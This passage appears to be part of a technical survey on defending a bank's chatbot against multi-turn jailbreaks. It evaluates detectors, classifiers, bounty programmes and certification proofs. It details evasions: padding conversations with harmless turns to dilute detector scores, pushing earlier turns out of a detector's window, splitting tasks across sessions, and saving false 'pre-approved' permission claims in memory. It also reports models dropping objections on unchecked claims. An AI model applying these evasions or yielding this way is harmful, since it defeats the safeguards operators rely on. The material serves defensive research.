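Yan and colleagues set the allowance to the average score of harmless conversations, so ordinary turns cancel out on average. But because the total can't drop below zero, random fluctuations still tend to push it up over a long conversation. This may have mattered little in their experiments, where attack conversations averaged about five turns and harmless ones were of similar length. A bank with longer conversations would do better with a larger allowance.

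### Padding the conversation with harmless turns

A user can lower the total by asking ordinary questions. Each question that scores 0.10 takes 0.10 off the total. If the student asks two such questions about mortgages after turn 4, the total falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The request for five paragraphs then raises it only to 0.50, so there is no alarm.

More generally, if a harmless turn scores *b*, cancelling a suspicious turn with score *x* takes (*x* − *k*) / (*k* − *b*) harmless turns. A turn that scores 0.45 takes 2.5 harmless turns to cancel. Padding therefore works, but it makes the conversation several times longer. A patient user might do better with smaller steps, because turns that score 0.20 or less never raise the total. The bank could lower the allowance, but honest customers would then set off more alarms.

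The timing of the harmless turns also matters. Ten of them at the start don't help the student, because the total can't fall below zero. Without that floor, they would lower the total to −1.00, which would offset later increases. An average has no such protection, and ten harmless opening turns would cut the average in the example from 0.32 to 0.17.

Corll's own method is only partly protected. It is meant for firewalls that can't practically run a language model on every message, so it scores each turn by searching for suspicious phrases. A conversation's score is the score of its most suspicious turn, plus 0.45 times the share of turns that contain any suspicious phrase, plus bonuses for other signs, such as phrases of several different kinds. The firewall blocks the conversation when the score reaches 0.70.

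Four turns that each score 0.50 give a total of 0.50 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95 if they contain the same kind of phrase and earn no bonuses. If the user adds six harmless turns, the share of turns with such a phrase falls to 40% and the total to 0.68, so the conversation gets through. In Corll's test, the method caught 534 of 588 attacks, and harmless opening turns had diluted the score in 15 of the 54 it missed.

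A program had assembled nearly all of those attacks from sentences in known attack prompts, so they contained the sort of phrases the method looks for. The method adds up the scores of individual turns, which can't help if every turn scores zero, and it caught nothing on two other collections, one of them made up of Crescendo-style attacks.

### A network trained on nearly 100,000 conversations

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a network to judge the conversation as a whole. It works at two levels:

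- A language encoder reads each message separately and produces a summary of it, along with a representation of each word or word fragment (a "token").
- A smaller four-layer network reads the summaries in order, with labels for who wrote each message. It can also look back at the individual tokens before it gives the probability of an attack.

This arrangement saves a lot of computation. The detector reads up to 24 messages of 256 tokens, or 6,144 tokens. An ordinary transformer that read them as one text would compare about 37.7 million pairs of tokens in each layer. Reading the messages separately reduces this to about 1.6 million pairs, and the second level adds relatively little computation.

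Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks, and tested it on another 14,038. They also tested some general-purpose language models and versions of the detector with parts removed.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Second level sees only the summaries | 90.8% | 5.1% |
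| Simple average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The third row is good evidence that the method of combining messages matters, since that version used the same encoder and differed only in how it combined the summaries. Averaging the summaries loses a localised signal, just as averaging scores does. The second row suggests that looking back at individual words mainly prevents false alarms. Hu and colleagues say that without this step the detector tended to mistake ordinary step-by-step instruction for an attack.

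The comparison with Claude is less informative because the detector was trained on tens of thousands of attacks of the same general kinds as those in the test, including slow escalation, a single bad request late in a harmless chat, and a final request to turn harmless context into something harmful. Programs generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks. The harmless conversations in the training and test sets also came mostly from the same four public collections.

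Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared an opening or ending with a training conversation, which prevents the detector from relying on memorized conversations. This filtering doesn't remove similarities in how a generator writes, so their description of the test as "out-of-distribution" seems too strong.

The detector keeps only the 24 most recent messages, so a user can also pad the conversation with a dozen harmless turns to push everything earlier out of view. The user would still have to get the refused content within the messages the detector sees, but if a harmful goal has been split into pieces, the detector would no longer see the earlier ones.

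### The shape of a conversation's path

A detector could look at how the conversation moves instead of looking for suspicious content. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) used an encoder to turn each message into a point in space and joined the points into a path. It measured the path's total length *L*, the straight-line distance *D* between its ends, and its directness *D* / *L*, which is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for one that returns to where it started. Other features, such as the longest run of steps in which a coordinate never rose, described how the path changed over time.

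One study ran the Crescendo attack 7,525 times against four models, with a limit of eight turns, and about 70% of the attacks succeeded. Simple classifiers then distinguished successful attacks from failed ones by the shape of the conversation's path, with an AUROC of 0.99. This means they ranked a random successful attack above a random failed one 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

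This result mostly reflected the length of the conversations. Attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks used all eight. Any measurement that grows with the number of turns therefore predicts the outcome. When Ozmen and Majumdar removed the number of turns from the features, path length served as a substitute and the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

They then kept only conversations of at least six turns and used the first six turns of each. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and it was 0.61 with only the first two turns. These scores are better than guessing but far too low to justify ending a conversation. The test also left out most of the successful attacks, because only about 640 of 5,200 lasted six turns or more, so we don't know how well the method would predict shorter attacks.

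Ozmen and Majumdar suggest using the features as an early warning before harmful content appears. Their experiment doesn't quite support this, because it included no ordinary conversations. It shows that the path helps somewhat in predicting whether a Crescendo attack will work, but the bank first needs to know whether its customer is attacking. A customer moving from savings accounts to mortgages to pensions might also follow a fairly direct path.

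### Testing a single-message detector in dialogue

GradSafe, an existing detector for single messages, can also be extended to conversations. It pairs a user's message with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how to change the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. GradSafe therefore scores a new message by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the average gradient for known harmful requests, and a higher score means the message is more suspicious.

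Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to windows of one or more consecutive user messages and took the highest score in the conversation. The detector never saw the assistant's replies. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 537 attack conversations written by people, then repeated the test with successful Crescendo attacks and with another model. These are the AUROC figures for distinguishing attacks from ordinary conversations:

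| Attacks | Ordinary conversations | Model | One message | Three messages | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Synthetic | Llama | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Human-written | Real | Llama | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Crescendo | Real | Llama | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written | Real | Qwen | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The first two rows use the same attacks, so the difference between them comes entirely from the ordinary conversations. The synthetic ones were polished chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, while the real ones came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Length also explains part of the gap, because most of the synthetic chats had only two turns, whereas Sheta and colleagues chose real ones that matched the attacks in length.

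The practical effect was worse than the fall in AUROC suggests. With three-message windows, the threshold that worked best on synthetic data flagged 9% of the synthetic conversations and 91% of the real ones, so a bank that bought a detector based on the synthetic results would have blocked nearly everyone.

On Llama, the detector performed worse with more context. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless messages pulling the gradient away from the harmful direction, the same dilution that weakens an average. On Qwen, however, using the whole history worked slightly better than using any window, so the results don't support short windows in general. All the Qwen results were close to guessing.

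The figures in the Crescendo row are well below 0.5, which means the attackers' messages usually looked more innocent than those of ordinary users. This fits the method, in which the attacker asks calm, general questions and the model supplies the harmful material. A detector that reads only the user's messages therefore has little to find, which is another reason to score the assistant's replies as well when enforcing a topic restriction.

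### Misleading the attacker instead of raising an alarm

*D-Judge*, the defence that misleads an automated attacker's scoring system, needs no alarm threshold because it rewords every reply. A small model is trained to keep each reply's meaning while making it look more harmful to the "judge" model that does the scoring. A second model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If they don't, the first model tries again, up to five times.

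Five multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o succeeded 58% of the time on average without a defence and 9% with this one. The best conventional classifier, which judged each turn separately, reduced the average only to 40%. Two detectors that tracked risk across turns reduced it even less, to 50% and 54%, so tracking the conversation did not guarantee a better result.

Some of D-Judge's success comes from attacks that stop too early because the misled judge rates a harmless reply as having achieved the goal. When the researchers made the strongest attack, X-Teaming, continue after such ratings, its success rate rose from 17% to 31%, still well below the 73% without a defence. The defence's effect also depended on the judge. In a separate comparison, it reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 52% to 6% with GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65% to 35% with GPT-5.4.

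The defence also rewrites replies to ordinary users. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten, GPT-4's average fell from 8.99 to 8.34. Scores fell by 1.4 points for writing and 1.3 for humanities, while mathematics didn't change and coding improved slightly. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, the results were almost the same with and without rewriting. The MT-Bench drop may overstate the loss in quality, because the defence is designed to mislead the kind of model that does the grading.

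Rewriting would also delay a 300-token answer by about 2.4 seconds, at 5.4 milliseconds per token and an average of 1.5 attempts per reply. A bank might worry more about tone, since it would be deliberately sending customers replies worded to look worse to a machine. If it also used an output classifier, it should check replies before rewriting them, because in one test on moderately harmful replies, 58% of the rewrites changed Llama Guard's verdict from safe to unsafe.

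The researchers acknowledge that the defence probably won't work against prompts an attacker has already perfected on another model, because the attacker no longer needs the feedback.

### False alarms across turns and customers

False alarms add up in a detector that makes a decision after every turn. If it wrongly flags 1% of turns, independently, it interrupts 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of honest 20-turn conversations. To interrupt only 1% of them, the bank would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per turn.

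In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A customer with an unusual but legitimate problem may set off several in a row, so the same number of false alarms would affect fewer customers. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, anywhere from 1% to 20% of 20-turn conversations could be interrupted.

The 2.8% false alarm rate that Hu and colleagues report comes from one decision on each finished conversation. If the bank ran the same detector after every turn and acted on the first alarm, the rate would stay the same or rise.

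The rarity of attacks matters even more, as it does in detecting grooming. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations is right in only about 1% of its alarms. The same detector looks very different where attacks are common:

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
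| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

Most published tests are near the bottom of this table. Hu and colleagues report that 96% of their detector's alarms were correct, but 42% of their test conversations were attacks. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 300 would be correct. Corll reports 82% on a test set with 5.5% attacks, and under the same conditions that figure would fall to less than 1%. Corll takes the 82% as a sign that the method is ready for production use, but it isn't ready unless attacks are far more common than one in 10,000.

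Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and a detector catches 95% of attacks. For half its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary conversation in 10,500. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is that low, a tester would need about 31,500 ordinary conversations, even if none of them set off an alarm. Corll used 10,066 and Hu and colleagues used 8,182.

The bank's alarms may be right more often than this suggests, because people probably ask a bank's assistant for homework help more often than they try to get instructions for a weapon. If one conversation in 100 goes off-topic, about half the alarms would be right. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the bank responds. Having the assistant ask "Is this about your account?" would annoy few people, but the bank could not justify locking the account if nearly every alarm were false.

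### Unfamiliar attacks and attackers who adapt

Synthetic attacks, like synthetic ordinary conversations, can make a detector look more accurate than it is. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested combinations of existing classifiers with a measure of how unusual each reply was. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary conversations, their best versions missed 3% and 13% of attacks on two sets generated by language models. On a third set, which combined human-written attack prompts with ordinary conversations from WildChat, the best version missed 47%. Both the attacks and the ordinary conversations differed from those in the first two sets, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the task harder.

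Detectors trained on single messages don't transfer well to whole conversations either. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) describes a detector trained without any multi-turn data. It reached an F1 score of 0.70 on 2,400 conversations, about half of them attacks. A detector that flagged every conversation in an evenly balanced set would score 0.67, though the paper calls its result notable.

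Yan and colleagues generated their harmless conversations with GPT-4o and replaced any that a safety classifier flagged. They matched each conversation to an attack on the same topic so that the detector could not rely on the subject alone. But replacing the flagged conversations removed the borderline cases that cause false alarms in real traffic. The researchers acknowledge that the detector may need retraining for entirely new kinds of attack.

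None of these detectors was tested against an attacker trying to evade it. Hu and colleagues leave robustness to adaptive attacks for future work, and Sheta and colleagues exclude attackers who optimise against the gradient score. Crescendo evaded their detector without being designed to, so an attack designed for that purpose would presumably be at least as successful.

The researchers tested D-Judge against one simple adaptation, in which the attacker told its automated judge that replies might have been reworded and asked for stricter scoring. This made little difference, and X-Teaming still succeeded only 17% of the time. They didn't test an attacker who reads the replies instead of using an automated judge.

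A student who knows nothing about the cumulative sum method could still adapt to it. After an alarm at turn 5, the student could open a new session, where the total restarts at zero, and try mixing in questions about mortgages. If customers have to log in, the bank could carry the total over between sessions. The student would then need to ask more harmless questions to bring the total down, but so would an honest customer who had come close to an alarm the day before.

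## Red-teaming and observation of deployed classifiers

Researchers tested the detectors in the previous section mostly on fixed collections of attacks. Red-teaming is a harder test because people try to get past a classifier, see what happens and try again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had people spend thousands of hours red-teaming the classifiers that guard its models against requests for help with weapons. Other evidence comes from real use, including some hackers' own chat logs, which they left exposed online.

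Red-teaming can show roughly how much effort an evasion takes, and observation can show which evasions people try. Neither gives an attack success rate that a bank could apply to its own customers, because those customers may be quite unlike red-teamers and careless hackers.

### Training a classifier from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. Its rules on chemical weapons allow a model to explain high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

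A language model without safety training then wrote questions in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreaking techniques. They also used a model to generate new attacks, some spread over several turns. To limit false refusals, they added a large pool of harmless questions. If a new threat appears, they can rewrite the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real examples.

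They trained an input classifier and an output classifier this way. The output classifier works while the model is still writing, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as one estimate passes a threshold, so what matters is the highest estimate so far:

*p*ₜ = max(*q*₁, …, *q*ₜ)

Here *q*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*. Harmless text later in the reply can't dilute this score as it would an average.

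### The first bounty programme

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company whose programmes pay people to report security flaws. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The test used ten questions.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got answers to more than six questions. Participants did extract some harmful information.

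The prototype also refused far too many requests to be practical for everyday use. A later version built on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of attacks with this version in place, compared with 14% without classifiers. But people spent their 3,000 hours of red-teaming on the prototype, so the best evidence of robustness and the best evidence of practicality come from different classifiers.

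### Why the output classifier needed the conversation

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways attackers got around the pair of classifiers in later tests. In the first, they scattered pieces of a harmful request through innocent material, such as computer code, and had the model reassemble them, so there was no single passage for the input classifier to flag. In the second, they used the word substitution that led to the exchange classifier, for example calling a chemical a food flavouring.

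The disguises make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly when asked normally, but 49% and 32% under two attacks of this kind. That is a much larger drop than disguised questions caused in OffTopicEval. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that people could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

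Their exchange classifier first checks the prompt, then keeps checking the reply in the context of the conversation as the assistant writes it. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifiers worked well when given the reply too. But a larger model now had to read everything the assistant wrote, which increased the compute used by the classifiers by half.

### Making the exchange classifier cheaper

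Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes on about 10%. Its flags only trigger a second check, so Anthropic could let it raise many more false alarms without annoying users.

Suppose the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3, which is roughly the ratio here. The two-stage cascade runs the large one on only 10% of exchanges, so it uses an average of 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange, compared with 3 for running the large one on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the 1.3 units, so the researchers had to replace it to save much more.

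They replaced it with a probe, which reuses activations that the guarded model computes anyway while it writes. At token *t*, the probe multiplies the activations from all layers, *ψ*ₜ, by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

It then averages recent scores so that one odd word doesn't stop a reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the method takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

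Each of the probe's training labels covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can open with text that would be just as natural in a harmless one. This difficulty also affects gradual steering. If training penalised the probe for every low score in a harmful exchange, the probe would learn to give ordinary openings high scores. To avoid this, the researchers weighted each token in proportion to e^*z̄*, where *z̄* is its averaged score. A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3, so the probe incurs little penalty for giving the opening a low score.

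In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two scores are combined:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so an attacker who evades one may not evade the other. If the classifier's score were −1 and the probe's were 3, the combined score would still be 1.2.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
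|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are the most reliable result in this table. If the first system added about as much to the model's running cost as the version Sharma and colleagues measured, the last system would add less than 1%.

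Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. The first system in the table already had most of that improvement, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. Still, one refusal in 2,000 queries is low. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on real traffic without affecting users, and it includes refusals of any genuine attacks as well as false refusals.

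### How much the bounty results prove

An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability in the table if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The exchange classifier had 0.9 such vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries, compared with 1.9 for the old pair. Anthropic reports in its summary that the new classifier cut successful attempts by more than half.

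These counts are too small to support that with much confidence. If the two systems were equally vulnerable per query, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. For the final system, with one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the figure is about 15%. Both figures assume that queries are independent, but one person may send thousands in pursuit of a single idea, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

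Attackers also took longer to break the exchange classifier. Four universal jailbreaks against the old pair took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the participants' estimates, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. But the systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers revised the questions and bounties before they tested the cascade.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. They averaged nearly two queries a minute, so some had presumably automated their attempts.

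No bounty participant had found a jailbreak that got answers to all the cascade's test questions at a level of detail similar to an unguarded model's. According to a footnote about the cascade, however, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty in which no one finds such a jailbreak therefore shows only that a particular group of people failed within the time they were willing to spend, and another group may do better.

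Bounty participants differ from typical attackers in other ways. They know which system they are facing, and the programme pays them for breadth, so they have little reason to pursue a single answer. Other attackers' effort could range from less than 30 hours for a student who wants an essay to far more for a government that wants a weapon. The counts also pool every kind of attack, so they don't measure how well the classifiers resist gradual steering.

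### Blocking a few subjects or permitting only one

Several of the results are hard to transfer to topic restrictions, because Anthropic's classifiers block a narrow set of dangerous subjects and let everything else through, while a topic restriction allows only a narrow set of subjects.

A bank could easily describe permitted requests in a constitution for its assistant, but the constitution would also have to cover forbidden requests, which include trench warfare, Python, poetry and everything else that isn't banking. Yunis and colleagues had the same problem with new kinds of excluded request.

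The low refusal rate may not transfer either. Few people who talk to Claude ask about anything close to nerve agents, so a classifier can be strict about all related questions and still refuse only one query in 2,000. But a bank's customers often ask about taxes, house prices and inflation, which are close to the limit of what the bank permits.

Classifiers can wrongly block people whose work is close to a forbidden subject much more often than the average false refusal rate suggests. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A bank should therefore measure its false refusal rate separately for customers with unusual but legitimate questions.

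The two kinds of restriction also fail at different points. Anthropic's researchers focus on universal jailbreaks because they think a non-expert would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon. The bank's restriction fails as soon as the assistant writes one essay. By the bank's standard, the prototype in the first bounty programme also failed, because participants got some forbidden information out of it.

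### When the classifier isn't running

In the first programme, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. As a result, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak even though the classifier had worked. Sharma and colleagues conclude that red-teamers should test the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a later, much larger gap, in which the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Without logs, nobody could find the flagged exchanges except by going back to the raw transcripts.

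No amount of red-teaming on the main product would have revealed this. A bank could easily make a similar mistake by adding the classifier to its website but forgetting its mobile app. An easy check would be to send a few obviously off-topic messages through every route each day.

### Cisco's tests of commercial chatbots

Anthropic tested its own classifiers, but the network equipment company Cisco has tested other companies' finished products. In July 2026, Constantin reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. This is direct evidence that gradual steering works on commercial chatbots, including Claude, even though Anthropic builds classifiers to block this subject.

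The result doesn't necessarily contradict those of the bounty programmes. A conversation that yields some information about a weapon can count as a bypass, whereas a bounty participant needed detailed answers to at least six questions to register a high-risk vulnerability. In a proposed framework for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe their severity. Without one, "bypassed" can mean very different things in two reports about the same model.

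Constantin's headline also mentions success rates of up to 88%. That figure probably comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a broader Cisco report published in May, since it matches the highest rate there. Conley and Chang tested 15 models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026). Cisco's summary gives attack success rates of 2% to 65% with a single prompt and 8% to 88% over several turns.

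Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro was more than 55 points higher over several turns than with single prompts, while the rates for all three Amazon Nova models were lower. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest of all the models tested over several turns.

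If the longer test had started with the same prompts and continued, success could not have fallen much except by chance. The two tests must therefore have differed in their attacks or their scoring, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of extra turns. The bank still has a practical reason to run both, because Conley and Chang found that they rank the models differently.

The choice of judge could also change these figures a lot, as it did in MT-JailBench. Cisco isn't a neutral tester, because it sells a security product to companies using AI and benefits commercially if models look weak. Chang and Varakantam (2026) promote that product in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, and Chang also co-wrote the May report. Anthropic has a similar commercial interest in its classifiers looking strong.

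### What attackers' own logs show

Cisco's threat intelligence group, Cisco Talos (2026), studied how attackers behave outside red-teaming exercises. *Keep Going Bro, You've Got This* examines records left behind by people using AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, for fraud, hacking and vulnerability research.

Talos found that users often got the model to comply just by claiming to own the equipment they were targeting, or to be taking part in a security competition or a bug bounty. It found no sophisticated encoding. Other users split the work across several sessions and files so that no part looked alarming. One group divided its hacking operations among more than a dozen specialised agents, gave each a narrow task in neutral language, and met little or no resistance. This is session splitting in actual use, which Li and colleagues' experiments did not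 cover.

One case resembles gradual steering. A user with little programming knowledge said they wanted to test their home network's defences against floods of traffic. After some questions, the model built the tools. Later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model kept objecting from then on, but it had already delivered the basic version. Even a detector that read the entire session might have flagged it too late, because the evidence that would have justified a refusal appeared only in those later messages.

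In another case, a user wanted to email tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients hadn't signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the user replied that the recipients were former members of his site, the model accepted this without checking and dropped its objection. It also helped justify its own compliance by suggesting an innocent reason, which the user hadn't offered, why the data sets bore other companies' names.

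A third user saved the claim of permission in the assistant's long-term memory, stating that all targets were "pre-approved", so every new session began with that claim in place. An attacker who opens a new session usually loses the progress made in the last conversation, but memory can preserve it. A bank that gives its assistant memory should probably not let customers save anything in it that relates to the topic restriction.

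The cases Talos reports are more mixed than its conclusion that guardrails accomplished little. Models often demanded proof of authorisation from people who seemed to be novices, and one refused to change anything on a live system, whether or not the work was for a bug bounty. Another user gave up persuading a model and switched to an uncensored one. Talos treats that switch as a failure, which makes sense when the aim is to prevent hacking. It would be a success for a topic restriction, because a bank whose chatbot refuses to write a student's essay doesn't mind if the student gets it elsewhere.

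The logs are a skewed sample. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed them online, so more careful people are missing. Many people who gave up after an early refusal are presumably missing too, since they would have left little behind. Talos's statement that most actors could persuade the models to comply therefore describes only its collection and can't be used as a success rate. Talos also acknowledges that it often couldn't tell genuine security research from a cover story.

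False claims of permission should be less useful against a topic restriction than against a restriction on hacking. Whether it is acceptable to probe a server depends on who owns it, which the model can't check. But an essay on the First World War is off-topic for a bank's chatbot no matter who asks. A student who wanted one would have to claim that it had something to do with banking, and a classifier could judge that from the text.

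### Asking the model to report on its own conversations

Anthropic has also begun having Claude check its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may have been harmful and in what way, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

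The method adds little computation because the model has just processed the whole conversation and still has the results in memory. A separate classifier would have to process the conversation again. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), reports that the extra computation is less than 2%.

Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude misuse that both missed. Ifeng also reports that Anthropic trained Claude for the task on assessments written by a more capable model. Some of the agreement may therefore come from Claude having learned that model's judgements, including any mistakes.

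The result also depends on a capable model. According to Ifeng, the smallest of four models that Anthropic tested caught about 16% of violations at the same false-positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. A bank that runs its assistant on a small model to save money is unlikely to get the same results with this method.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model judging the conversation is the same one the user may have just fooled. This is a serious worry for gradual steering because, in the study of Crescendo's effect inside models, harmful replies looked more like benign text when the model had the whole conversation, which self-assessment also uses. But asking a model to review a conversation is different from asking it to continue one, and Zhang and colleagues report that the method revealed large-scale misuse that their other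 tools had missed. The 78% figure is an average over all flagged conversations, including those where Claude refused, so it doesn't measure how often Claude notices that it has been fooled.

Self-assessment worked poorly at blocking attacks as they happened. Ifeng reports that it reduced attack success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which message had triggered a block and try another. Anthropic therefore uses it after the fact. Each night the system groups flags by customer, and the safety team reviews accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. One such review found more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

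This lets the defender look across sessions and denies the attacker immediate feedback. It also makes long searches riskier, because someone who sent two attempts a minute, like the average bounty participant, would probably collect many flags before finding anything that worked. Because attacks are so rare, the 1% false-positive rate would be a problem if every flag led to a refusal, but it matters less when staff review only accounts with repeated serious flags.

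Checking conversations after the fact might suit a topic restriction better than a restriction on weapons information, because the assistant has already answered by the time anyone reads the flag. When the answer is about weapons, that may be too late, but one history essay does the bank almost no harm, and the bank mainly needs to know whether this keeps happening. The flagged conversations would also supply some of the missed cases that a bank, unlike Hotmail, can't expect its users to report.

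## Proofs that bound a model's off-topic output

Unlike red-teaming, a mathematical proof can cover every possible conversation. But it establishes only the statement proved, which may be weaker than the guarantee the bank wants.

The domain certification proof of Emde and colleagues comes closest to certifying a topic restriction. They show how to build a system whose probability of producing any given text has a known upper limit, whatever the user types. For many off-topic texts, that limit is extremely small. But a model can write an enormous number of off-topic texts, so the limits on individual texts don't necessarily keep the total probability of off-topic output low.

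### From one text to a set of texts

Let *L*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a language model *L* answers the prompt *x* with exactly the text *y*. An atomic certificate for *y* is a number *ε*(*y*) such that

*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *ε*(*y*) for every prompt *x*

"Every prompt" includes strings of gibberish and jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

A domain certificate extends this to a set *F* of forbidden texts. A model has a domain certificate of *ε* if, for every prompt, it produces each text in *F* with probability at most *ε*. The bound for the whole set is therefore the largest of the atomic certificates' bounds for the texts in *F*.

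The deployer decides what belongs in *F*. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would want to extract a text and whether it could do any harm. For a medical assistant, "The sky is blue" is off topic, but the deployer can leave it out of *F* because nobody gains from extracting it. A love poem is also harmless, but the deployer may prefer to forbid it to save money, since many users might ask for poetry.

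Nobody can list every forbidden text, so Emde and colleagues use a finite collection of off-topic texts to stand in for *F*. They can calculate a valid bound for any given text, but the worst bound in the collection may be much better than the worst bound in *F*.

### How VALID works

An ordinary language model has no useful atomic certificates, because a user can often get it to produce a text just by asking it to repeat that text. Emde and colleagues' algorithm, VALID, adds a guide model *G*, a small language model trained only on permitted text. The guide gives each reply a probability *G*(*y*) without seeing the prompt. The system then works as follows:

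1. The main model *L* writes a complete reply *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. The system calculates how probable the reply is under each model, *L*(*y* | *x*) and *G*(*y*).
3. If log₂ [*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*, the system sends the reply. The deployer sets the threshold *k*.
4. Otherwise, the system discards the reply and goes back to step 1. After *T* failed attempts, it declines to answer.

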